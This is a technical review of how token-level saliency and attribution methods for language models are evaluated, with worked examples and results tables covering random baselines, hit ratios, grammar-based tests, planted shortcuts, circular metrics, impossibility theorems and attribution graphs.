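A random control can also mislead if it keeps more or less of the prompt than the method does. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this when scoring whole sentences of a prompt in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Their random scores put most of the weight on a few sentences, to resemble sparse explanations. They then measured how well a model reproduced a target sentence when given only the selected sentences, minus how well it did when given only the rest of the prompt.

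For random selections with Llama-3.1-8B, this gap was 0.408 − 0.652 = −0.244. It is negative because a small random selection usually contains less of the necessary information than the rest of the text, so zero is the wrong standard for a small selection. When Llama selected sentences as important for its own output, the gap on a log-likelihood measure was −0.147, which is higher than the −0.180 for random selections. This comparison is fair only if both selections contained about the same number of sentences.

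Huang and Chan measured the same problem in the original Soft-NS, where a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Method | Words kept, on average | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
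| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing zeroes token representations one by one. DeepLIFT, which is related to gradient times input, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. Because random scores contain no information about the model, their success must come from keeping about 80 words when most methods kept about 20.

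Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same share of words, π. It raises each score s_i to a power α and chooses α so that

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45, and the target is π = 0.6. Setting α to 0.5 takes the square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking stays the same. The corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, use these new scores as the probabilities of keeping and removing tokens. Huang and Chan calculate them for 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the area under the curve.

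The table gives the averages over five datasets. Higher is better.

| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
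| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

With equal amounts of text, every method beats random scores on π-Soft-NS, but some don't on π-Soft-NC. Attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent score below random there on Llama. On Mistral, the plain gradient and gradient times input score below random, and integrated gradients ties with it.

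The contrast is larger when the datasets are considered separately. Testing eight methods on five datasets with two models gives 80 comparisons with random scores. The methods beat random scores in all 80 comparisons on π-Soft-NS, but in only 47 on π-Soft-NC. On short film reviews with Mistral, all eight methods do worse than random scores on π-Soft-NC.

Redundancy could explain much of this difference. If a review praises a film in three places, keeping one of them may be enough to preserve the prediction, while removing one may change little because the model can use the others. One version of the test holds the attention weights at their original values, so the model can't shift its attention to the remaining praise. The results support this explanation, since only ReAGent falls below random on Llama's average π-Soft-NC, and only integrated gradients does on Mistral's, by 0.001. But four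 of the other methods beat random by less than 0.01 on Mistral, so the methods hardly do better than chance on that model.

ReAGent's poor results may be due to its settings. Huang and Chan stopped it after 32 steps to save time. It needed far more steps in Zhao and Shan's tests, so its scores may still have been close to their random starting values.

The correction also leaves one difference between the methods, because it equalizes only the average number of tokens removed. Suppose four tokens have scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. π-Soft-NC always removes two of them. If all four scores are 0.5, it still removes two on average, but it has a 1 in 16 chance of removing none and the same chance of removing all four. The effect of removing tokens is rarely proportional to their number, so the two sets of scores can get different results even if the tokens are equally important. Shuffling each method's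 corrected scores among the tokens would give it a control with the same spread.

On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT scored below random on average π-Soft-NC. Attention ranked second on this model, although it had scored below random on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Only Grad-ELLM beat random on this average for all three models, though the tuning of its layers gave it an advantage.

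Every method beat random scores on π-Soft-NS, which seems to contradict *ICE*, where keeping the top tokens did worse than keeping random sets in almost a third of cases. The results may differ because the tests keep different shares of the text. Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5, and their averages include those values. ICE keeps 20% of the tokens, and Huang and Chan's curves also show no advantage at that level. People usually read a saliency map for its few highest-scoring words, but both papers found the least evidence that the scores are better than chance in that range.

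## Do saliency methods find tokens that are known to matter?

A saliency method that beats random tokens chooses better than chance, but its choices may still be wrong. To check them, we need prompts where we already know which tokens the model uses. Researchers have tried to get such prompts by hiding a made-up fact in irrelevant text, applying rules of grammar, combining paragraphs on different subjects, and training a model to depend on a planted word.

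### A password in irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which checks whether a model can find one fact in a long text. Their prompts have four parts:

- a system prompt, which tells the model to give short answers based on the document
- a long irrelevant text, such as an essay about a weekend on an island
- a message inside that text: The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"
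- a question at the end that asks for the password.

They first make sure that the model answers correctly. Each saliency method then scores the prompt's tokens for their contribution to the output "Yin", and the scores are rescaled to add up to one. The hit ratio is the share of saliency outside the irrelevant text:

hit ratio = saliency on system prompt, message and question / total saliency

These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over different positions of the message.

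| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.50% | 1.88% |
| Gradient times input | 12.20% | 1.68% |
| TDD | 15.57% | 3.37% |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 6.62% |
| ABO | 41.75% | 18.83% |

If every token has the same score, the hit ratio is the relevant tokens' share of the prompt. That share is 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.88% at 4,000, so the system prompt, message and question must have about 75 tokens in total. At 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

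Zhang and colleagues' method, ABO, clearly outperforms the others. It also came first on Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. But even ABO assigned 58% of its saliency to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and 81% at 4,000.

### Why hit ratios fall as prompts get longer

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution errors get worse as prompts get longer. The hit ratio exaggerates the effect because it falls whenever the irrelevant text grows. The uniform baseline's hit ratio falls by three quarters between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, even though the baseline scores tokens the same way at both lengths.

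We can correct for length by dividing the average score of a relevant token by the average score of an irrelevant one. If h is the hit ratio, N the number of tokens and m the number of relevant tokens, this is

[h / (1 − h)] · [(N − m) / m]

For AT2 at 1,000 tokens, it is (0.2115 / 0.7885) × (925 / 75), or about 3.3. At 4,000 tokens it is 3.7, so AT2 distinguishes relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better in the longer prompt. ABO also improves, from 8.8 to 12.1. The other two methods get worse, with TDD falling from 2.3 to 1.8 and gradient times input from 1.7 to 0.9. These figures are approximate because the published hit ratios are averages over many prompts.

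A method can also rank every relevant token above all the others and still get a low hit ratio. If it gives each of the 75 relevant tokens a score of 10 and every other token a score of 1, its hit ratio is 45% at 1,000 tokens and 16% at 4,000, close to ABO's results. Squaring the scores raises these figures to 89% and 66% without changing the ranking. The hit ratio therefore favors methods with concentrated scores, and ABO's loss function includes a penalty meant to concentrate them.

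Other researchers remove small scores before they compare methods. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit for an AI search engine's answer among its sources, sets every competing method's scores below 0.05 to zero and rescales the rest. With 1,000 tokens the average score is 0.001, so prompt tokens would need a much lower cut-off. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) traces a model's outputs to documents in its training data, with invented facts as the known answers. To reduce what it calls dilution, it adds up only the highest token scores in each document. Reporting how many of the 75 highest-scoring tokens are relevant would be an even simpler fix for the password test, because it uses only the ranking.

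Negative scores can also push the hit ratio above 100%. If the relevant tokens have a total score of 3 and two irrelevant tokens have scores of 2 and −4, the total for all tokens is 1 and the hit ratio is 300%. With absolute values, the ratio is 3/9, or 33%. TDD and gradient times input both produce negative scores, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they handled these scores.

A method can also get a hit ratio of 100% without putting any saliency on the message, for example by putting it all on the colon at the end of the question. This could raise the hit ratio of TDD's forward score, which is often high for the last token because that token makes the target a plausible next word. The place name and its password are invented, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the message. The model probably didn't need the system prompt's instruction to be helpful, but saliency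 there also counts as correct. A separate hit ratio for the message would be more informative.

### Does the irrelevant text have no effect?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the irrelevant text has no causal effect on the answer. This may not be true, because every extra token takes a share of the attention and moves the message further from the question.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested how irrelevant text affects a very similar task. The prompts contain a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and end by asking for the code. Liu surrounded this sentence with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and compared the probability of the correct code with and without this extra text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the median loss in log-probability was at most 0.006 with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of extra text. Three other models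 were also almost unaffected at up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, which had a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens, equivalent to a fall of more than 40% in probability.

This mostly supports the assumption for neutral text, although Liu's models have at most 3 billion parameters and the filler is simpler than an essay. The result is also about the text as a whole, so individual words could still matter if some raise the probability of the answer and others lower it.

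The result also depends on how the text is removed. When Liu kept the filler's positions but blocked all attention to it, Qwen's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that blocking leaves between positions, which the model never encountered in training. The irrelevant text therefore has almost no effect when compared with a shorter prompt, but a large effect when compared with a prompt that has these gaps.

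Text that resembles the message can affect the model's prediction. In Liu's experiments, prompts without a conflicting code for the same word had average losses of 0.02 to 0.34, depending on the model, while prompts with at least one had losses of 1.38 to 3.24. A saliency method would be right to give a sentence with a conflicting code a high score, even though the sentence doesn't contain the correct answer.

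Neutral tokens can matter in other tasks too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower performance even when the extra tokens are only whitespace. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. If a test adds whitespace to exam questions, high saliency scores for the "irrelevant" tokens could therefore be correct.

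The password test avoids this by using a very easy task. Four of Liu's five models, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, found the code at least 97% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral. The answer appears word for word in the prompt, so a program that searched for "Yin" and put all its saliency there would have a hit ratio of 100% without using anything from inside the model. A high hit ratio is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on harder questions, where the model has to combine several facts or calculate something.

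### Pruning a long prompt

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that uses only the ranking. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts with questions about Wikipedia articles, then measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, in percent.

| Method | 10% removed | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
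| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient times input | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

ABO has a clear advantage only under heavy pruning. It leads AT2 by 0.5 points with half the tokens removed and by 15 points with 95% removed. It also came first at the 95% level on the other two models tested. These results are better evidence for ABO than its hit ratio, because pruning uses only the order of the scores, so concentrated scores don't help.

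The gradient methods also look better in the pruning results. Gradient times input was close to the uniform baseline in long password prompts, but here it kept almost 80% accuracy with half the prompt removed, against 45.5% for uniform scores. TDD had better hit ratios than both gradient methods on LLaMA-2 at every length, but did worse than both in every column of this table. The tests used different models and tasks, so these results don't prove that the hit ratio ranks methods wrongly, but they do show that a method with a low hit ratio can still rank tokens usefully.

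This test also has some problems. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how they broke ties between uniform scores. If the test also removed words from the question, a method could beat that baseline simply by ranking those words highly. The paper calls the task multiple-choice, but 0.0% is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the scores explain the correct answer or the model's own. If the target was the correct answer, ABO could find evidence that the model would otherwise have overlooked. The suggestion that pruning saves computing time is doubtful, because ABO first has to process the full prompt dozens of times, while answering the question directly takes one pass for the prompt plus the usual generation.

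### Rules of grammar

Grammar can also show which words should matter. Yin and Neubig wrote rules that mark the word in each BLiMP sentence that should determine which word comes next. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the rule marks "teenagers" as the reason for "themselves" instead of "herself". One of their main measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 / rank over all sentences. Here, rank is the position of the highest-ranked marked word in the saliency ranking. If the marked word ranks first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third, the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

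Random scores do quite well on this measure because the prompts are short. With one marked word among four tokens, their expected result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52. Yin and Neubig found that non-contrastive explanations, which don't use an alternative token, didn't always beat random scores. Contrastive explanations beat them in most cases, and their advantage over non-contrastive ones tended to be larger when the marked word was further from the prediction.

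Ferrando and colleagues used the same kind of test for ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit among the prompt's tokens. They added longer sentences that test subject-verb agreement, and prompts like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". All the methods in the table explain GPT-2 XL's preference for the correct word over an alternative. The last column shows on how many of the 14 datasets each method beat random scores.

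| Method | "A sketch of lights doesn't" | "Lee gave a grape to Evelyn" | Datasets above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.239 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.477 | 0.131 | 8 of 14 |
| Gradient norm | 0.686 | 0.829 | 10 of 14 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.576 | 0.643 | 12 of 14 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.945 | 1.000 | 14 of 14 |

ALTI-Logit's results are impressive, but the rules only identify the words the model is expected to rely on. Yin and Neubig acknowledge this, describing the evidence as what they believe "a priori" should matter. A model might choose "doesn't" because of "sketch", or because of the first word, "A", which is also singular.

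Ferrando and colleagues left out two of Yin and Neubig's datasets because of this problem. In sentences such as "Many people have", both "Many" and "people" are plural, so the model could use either. They also note that the models sometimes prefer the ungrammatical word. In those cases the rule still marks the same evidence, even though that evidence supports the grammatical word.

One of the rules is doubtful even as grammar. In "Even Danielle also leaves", it marks "Even" as the reason that "also" is acceptable and "ever" is not. But "Danielle ever leaves" is wrong too, because "ever" needs something like a negation or a question, and no token in the prompt represents a missing negation. On this dataset, ALTI-Logit scored 0.417 with GPT-2 Small, well below 0.599 for random scores. The low score may be due to a fault in the rule rather than in the method.

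The rule for "Evelyn" has more support. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues that traced how GPT-2 Small solves this task and found attention heads that use the first "Evelyn" to raise the logit for "Evelyn". But the rule doesn't count the second "Lee", which shows that Lee is the giver. A method that ranked the second "Lee" first and "Evelyn" second would score only 0.5, although both words should matter.

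### Paragraphs made from two sources

Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs to test HETA, a saliency method that combines attention, curvature and the effect of masking a token. Each paragraph begins with part of a story summary, continues with a science text, and ends with a question that the science text answers. In their example, a character returns to a village after a storm, then a sentence explains that photosynthesis mostly happens in leaves. The question is where photosynthesis takes place. The methods being tested look at the first token of the answer and score the tokens before it by their influence on it.

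Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the tokens necessary for the answer, and Pramanik and colleagues kept only the tokens that both had marked. They scored each saliency method by

DSA = saliency on marked tokens − saliency on the story

On GPT-J, HETA had a dependent sentence attribution (DSA) score of 4.80, compared with 3.60 for ReAGent, −0.34 for integrated gradients and −0.44 for attention rollout. HETA also came first on the other three models.

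These numbers don't fit the definition. The saliency over the two parts of the paragraph adds up to 1, and HETA's scores can't be negative, so its DSA can't be higher than 1. If the figures are percentages, HETA put only about five percentage points more saliency on the marked tokens than on the story, which would be a modest result.

The results from removing parts of HETA are also puzzling. Without the attention gate, HETA is a weighted sum of its curvature and information terms, so its DSA on any one paragraph should lie between the DSAs of the two terms alone. The reported averages are 2.97 for curvature, 2.74 for information and 1.68 for the two together. The combined average can fall outside the range if the weights vary between paragraphs, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Until someone explains the scale, the scores can at best be used to rank the methods.

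The marked tokens are again only expected to matter. GPT-4o and GPT-5 agreed closely (F1 score of 0.91), but they were judging what a reader needs to answer the question. GPT-J may have learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves, and could then answer from the question alone. Deleting the science text and asking again would show whether the model needs it. The password test largely avoids this problem because no training document could have contained the password to an invented place.

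The evidence is also always in the second half of the paragraph. This helps methods that favor recent tokens and hurts attention rollout, which tends to favor the start of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoided this bias by varying the message's position.

### Shortcuts planted in training data

The strongest evidence that a model uses particular tokens comes from an older test on text classifiers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments and trained models to rely on them. In the simplest version, one token sets the label to 0 and another sets it to 1, regardless of the rest of the text. In one of the two harder versions, an indicator token affects the label only if a second token is also present. In the other, the order of two tokens determines the label.

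They then tested whether the models relied on the shortcut, using new texts that contained it. Models trained with the shortcut averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing, so the shortcut must have determined the labels.

The table shows each method's precision, the fraction of the planted tokens that it ranked at the top, as a range over three datasets. A precision of 1 means that the method always found the whole shortcut. BERT is an early transformer, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time.

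| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |

The better method on BERT was often the worse one on the LSTM. A method that did well on a single-token shortcut could also do poorly on pairs, as when gradient times input fell from a perfect score to as low as 0.35 on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend testing a method on the kind of model and shortcut it is meant to explain.

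Gradient times input may have failed on BERT because BERT normalizes each token's embedding before processing it. Scaling the embedding therefore has almost no effect on the output, and gradient times input estimates the effect of scaling. If the gradients were taken just before the normalization, all the scores would be close to zero and the ranking would be mostly meaningless. This would also explain why integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Integrated gradients usually had higher precision with mask tokens as the baseline.

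We know that the model uses the marked token in single-token shortcuts, but we are less sure that it uses both tokens in a pair. A model could label every test text correctly by using only the indicator, or only whichever of the two tokens comes first. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by training on texts with just one of the tokens and an unchanged label, but neither check includes such texts. The gradient norm's precision of about 0.5 on the LSTM could therefore mean either that the method missed half of each shortcut or that the LSTM did not use both tokens. We could find out by testing the models on texts with only one of the two tokens.

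## Why can a score pass these tests and still mislead?

Planted shortcuts make good tests because the researchers know what the model relies on. Nobody knows this for an ordinary prompt, so most of the evidence for a saliency method comes from editing prompts. A method can do well on such a test because the test uses the same procedure as the method. Even when the procedures differ, a good result may not show that the scores answer the reader's question.

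### When the test repeats the method

If a test deletes only the top-ranked token and records how far the target's probability falls, no method can beat leave-one-out, which ranks tokens by that same drop. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that such tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful either one is. Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that leave-one-out also gets a perfect result on a test that correlates scores with the effects of single deletions. The result is perfect because the test correlates leave-one-out's scores with themselves.

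Ju and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT model that classified film reviews. Marg replaces a word with words that BERT predicts are likely in its place, and HEDGE scores a span of text by padding everything outside it. Higher values are better in every row.

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
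| Replaces the top words with BERT's guesses | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads the least important words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. The test in the last row changes two things at once, since it also edits the least important words instead of the most important ones, but both changes favor HEDGE.

Other tests can be circular too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that if a test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, every method that satisfies completeness passes automatically.

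Leave-one-out's advantage is less certain when a test removes many words. Zhou and Shah deleted words one after another from film-review sentences and subtracted average sufficiency from average comprehensiveness. Leave-one-out scored 0.469, slightly below integrated gradients at 0.481, even though integrated gradients never deletes a word. Random scores got 0.006. Leave-one-out probably fell short of integrated gradients because it never removes two words together, so it can miss the importance of redundant words.

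Zhou and Shah then searched directly for the ranking with the best result on this measure and reached 0.720. They ask why anyone would use another method if the measure defines a good explanation. In their experiments, the optimized rankings also did well on average on other measures and were competitive on tests with known answers. These results ease the concern, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. The known-answer tests are the better evidence, since the other measures also worked by deleting words.

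*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) improves the test results by manipulating the model's confidence on edited inputs, while the original predictions and explanations stay the same. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer for the full text. If we set its confidence to 100% for the highlighted words alone and to 0% for the remaining words, comprehensiveness rises to 0.8 and sufficiency reaches its best possible value. The explanation of the original text is no better than before, because only the model's behavior on texts with missing words has changed.

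The best answer to the circularity objection is to test a method with a different operator from the one it uses. *ICE* reports that attention did about equally well under two operators for one Qwen model on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 77.3% when the test deleted words and 77.5% when it filled the gaps with words from other texts (infill). Neither operator is always stricter. Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infill on long film reviews, but fell sharply on e-SNLI. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimizes insertion and deletion curves for image classifiers, also evaluates with two kinds of perturbation.

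TDD's backward score deletes the start of the prompt, so replacing "movies" with "movie" would be a more independent test than using another blank. If TDD still did well, the result would be unlikely to come from a similarity between the test's operator and TDD's own method. Changing the operator would not fix problems that come from giving each token a single number, however.

### Two negative words that make a positive phrase

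Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "not bad". An empty text gets 0, "not" alone gets −0.2 and "bad" alone gets −0.8, but the two words together get +0.4. The Shapley value averages what each word adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

φ(not) = ½ · [−0.2 + (0.4 − (−0.8))] = ½ · (−0.2 + 1.2) = +0.5

φ(bad) = ½ · [−0.8 + (0.4 − (−0.2))] = ½ · (−0.8 + 0.6) = −0.1

The scores correctly add up to 0.4, but the −0.1 for "bad" is misleading. Removing "bad" leaves "not", and the sentiment falls from +0.4 to −0.2, whereas a reader would naturally take the negative score to mean that removing the word would raise the sentiment.

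These scores would still pass the usual tests. In the insertion test, where a higher average is better, adding the words in order of their Shapley values takes the sentiment from 0 to −0.2 to 0.4, an average of 0.07. The opposite order averages −0.13. In the deletion test, where a lower average is better, removing the words in the same order averages −0.13, and the opposite order averages 0.07. The Shapley ranking is therefore the best possible on both tests. The misleading part of the scores is their sign, but the tests use only the order of the words.

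The leave-one-out scores, 1.2 for "not" and 0.6 for "bad", match the effect of deleting either word alone. But they add up to 1.8, and deleting both words changes the sentiment by only 0.4. No other pair of scores solves the problem. To match the sentiment of each word on its own, the scores would have to be −0.2 for "not" and −0.8 for "bad", which add up to −1.0 instead of 0.4.

Real models always have some of these interactions. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that the structure of transformers prevents them from representing the linear or additive models that many attribution methods use to approximate them. One number per token is therefore an approximation, though it may be close for some prompts.

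A natural solution is to score groups of tokens as well. We can describe "not bad" exactly with −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and an interaction of

0.4 − (−0.2) − (−0.8) = +1.4

The Shapley value splits this 1.4 equally between the two words, which raises the score for "bad" from −0.8 to −0.1. Reporting the interaction separately shows that each word is negative alone but the combination is strongly positive.

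Scoring groups of tokens is difficult because there are so many of them. A 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs, and longer phrases such as "not at all bad" need larger groups. HEDGE reduces the work by repeatedly splitting the text where the interaction is weakest, so it should keep "not bad" together until late in the process. The search that Chang and colleagues use to find redundant words also avoids scoring every group, but the effect of removing a set of words doesn't show the effect of removing each one. For example, removing both words from "not bad" lowers the sentiment by 0.4, while removing only "not" lowers it by 1.2.

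### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The "not bad" example is a single case, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Complete again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

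The theorem is about a user who has to choose between two descriptions of a model, using only the scores. For example, the output might rise or fall when a certain feature increases slightly. Let specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first description, and sensitivity the chance of correctly switching to the second, each for the worst-case model. For every decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

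A coin flip that ignores the scores also reaches 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than random guessing. Besides a complete and linear method, the theorem needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

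A small example shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But if x increases slightly, f rises and g falls. The score can't distinguish them because it depends on the distance from the baseline, while the question is about what happens near the input. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because any feature that both models ignore gets a score of 0.

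The theorem limits what scores can guarantee across all the models in a large class, so integrated gradients could still beat chance on a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, though none on text. In almost all of these experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which a feature should change and at detecting whether small changes to it matter. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

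The continuity condition also fits text poorly, because a word like "movies" can't change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would carry over to inputs with enough discrete values, and a similar problem occurs in prompts. A deletion-based Shapley value uses the model's output for prompts with and without "movies", but never for a prompt with "movie". Two models that respond identically to every deletion would therefore get the same scores, even if they respond differently to "movie". TDD has the same limitation, because it uses only fragments of the original prompt.

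The theorem doesn't apply to a method that fails one of its conditions, but such a method isn't guaranteed to answer the user's question either. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in output by a median of 47%. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced this to 17%. Integrated gradients therefore isn't complete on this model, so it fails one of the theorem's conditions.

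Nguyen's scores were still useful for ranking tokens. They beat random orderings on 91% of the predicted tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, and the size of the error in the scores' total was at most weakly related to these results. So completeness is a poor guide to how well a method will do when someone edits the prompt.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer to the theorem is to ask a narrower question and query the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit. They prove that n evaluations at random points can detect this with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

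1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it is roughly 20,000.

We can answer many simpler questions about prompts by running the model once more. To find out whether it would still prefer "were" after "The movie about Galileo", we can run it on that prompt, and no saliency score could answer the question more reliably. We can't check every combination of edits to a long prompt, so scores are still useful for suggesting which edits to try. The evidence then comes from running the model on the edited prompts.

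### When the model reads its own answer

The methods so far mostly explain one predicted token. In a longer answer, each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one. A prompt can therefore affect the end of an answer through the reasoning in between.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Mia has 4 boxes of 6 pens" and "She gives away 5 pens", and asks how many are left. The model writes "Mia starts with 4 × 6 = 24 pens" and then "24 − 5 = 19 pens are left". When it writes the second step, the model can use the "24" it has already written, so the prompt's sentence about the boxes may have little direct effect on that step. The answer still depends heavily on that sentence, because the 24 came from it.

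The usual approach scores the prompt for each part of the answer being explained and adds up the results. It discards the scores of earlier generated text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution and propose CAGE as a replacement. CAGE builds a graph in which every piece of the prompt and the answer is a node, and links run from earlier text to later generated text. Any saliency method can supply the raw scores T_ij, the influence of piece j on generated piece i. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one:

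A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(T_ik, 0)

It then adds up the influence along every path through the graph:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A² covers paths with two links, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. In the pen example, suppose the first generated sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from the boxes and 0.1 from the pens given away. The second gets 0.1 from the boxes, 0.3 from the pens given away and 0.6 from the first generated sentence.

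| Prompt sentence | Row attribution | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 boxes of 6 pens | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 |
| Gives away 5 pens | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 |

The order reverses once we include the influence that passes through the "24".

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on four Llama and Qwen models, using raw scores from five saliency methods. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose score was within 50% of an equal split. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

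Coverage is a weak measure because a score can easily satisfy it without any information about the model. In the paper's example, the odd-numbered sentences are relevant and the even-numbered ones are not. If a prompt has five sentences and three are relevant, an equal split gives each relevant sentence 1/3, and any score from 1/6 to 1/2 counts as correct. Giving all five sentences a score of 1/5 therefore achieves perfect coverage of 1, while CAGE's best average was 0.635. Equal scores achieve perfect coverage whenever at least half of the sentences are relevant, so CAGE's gains could come partly from spreading the scores more evenly.

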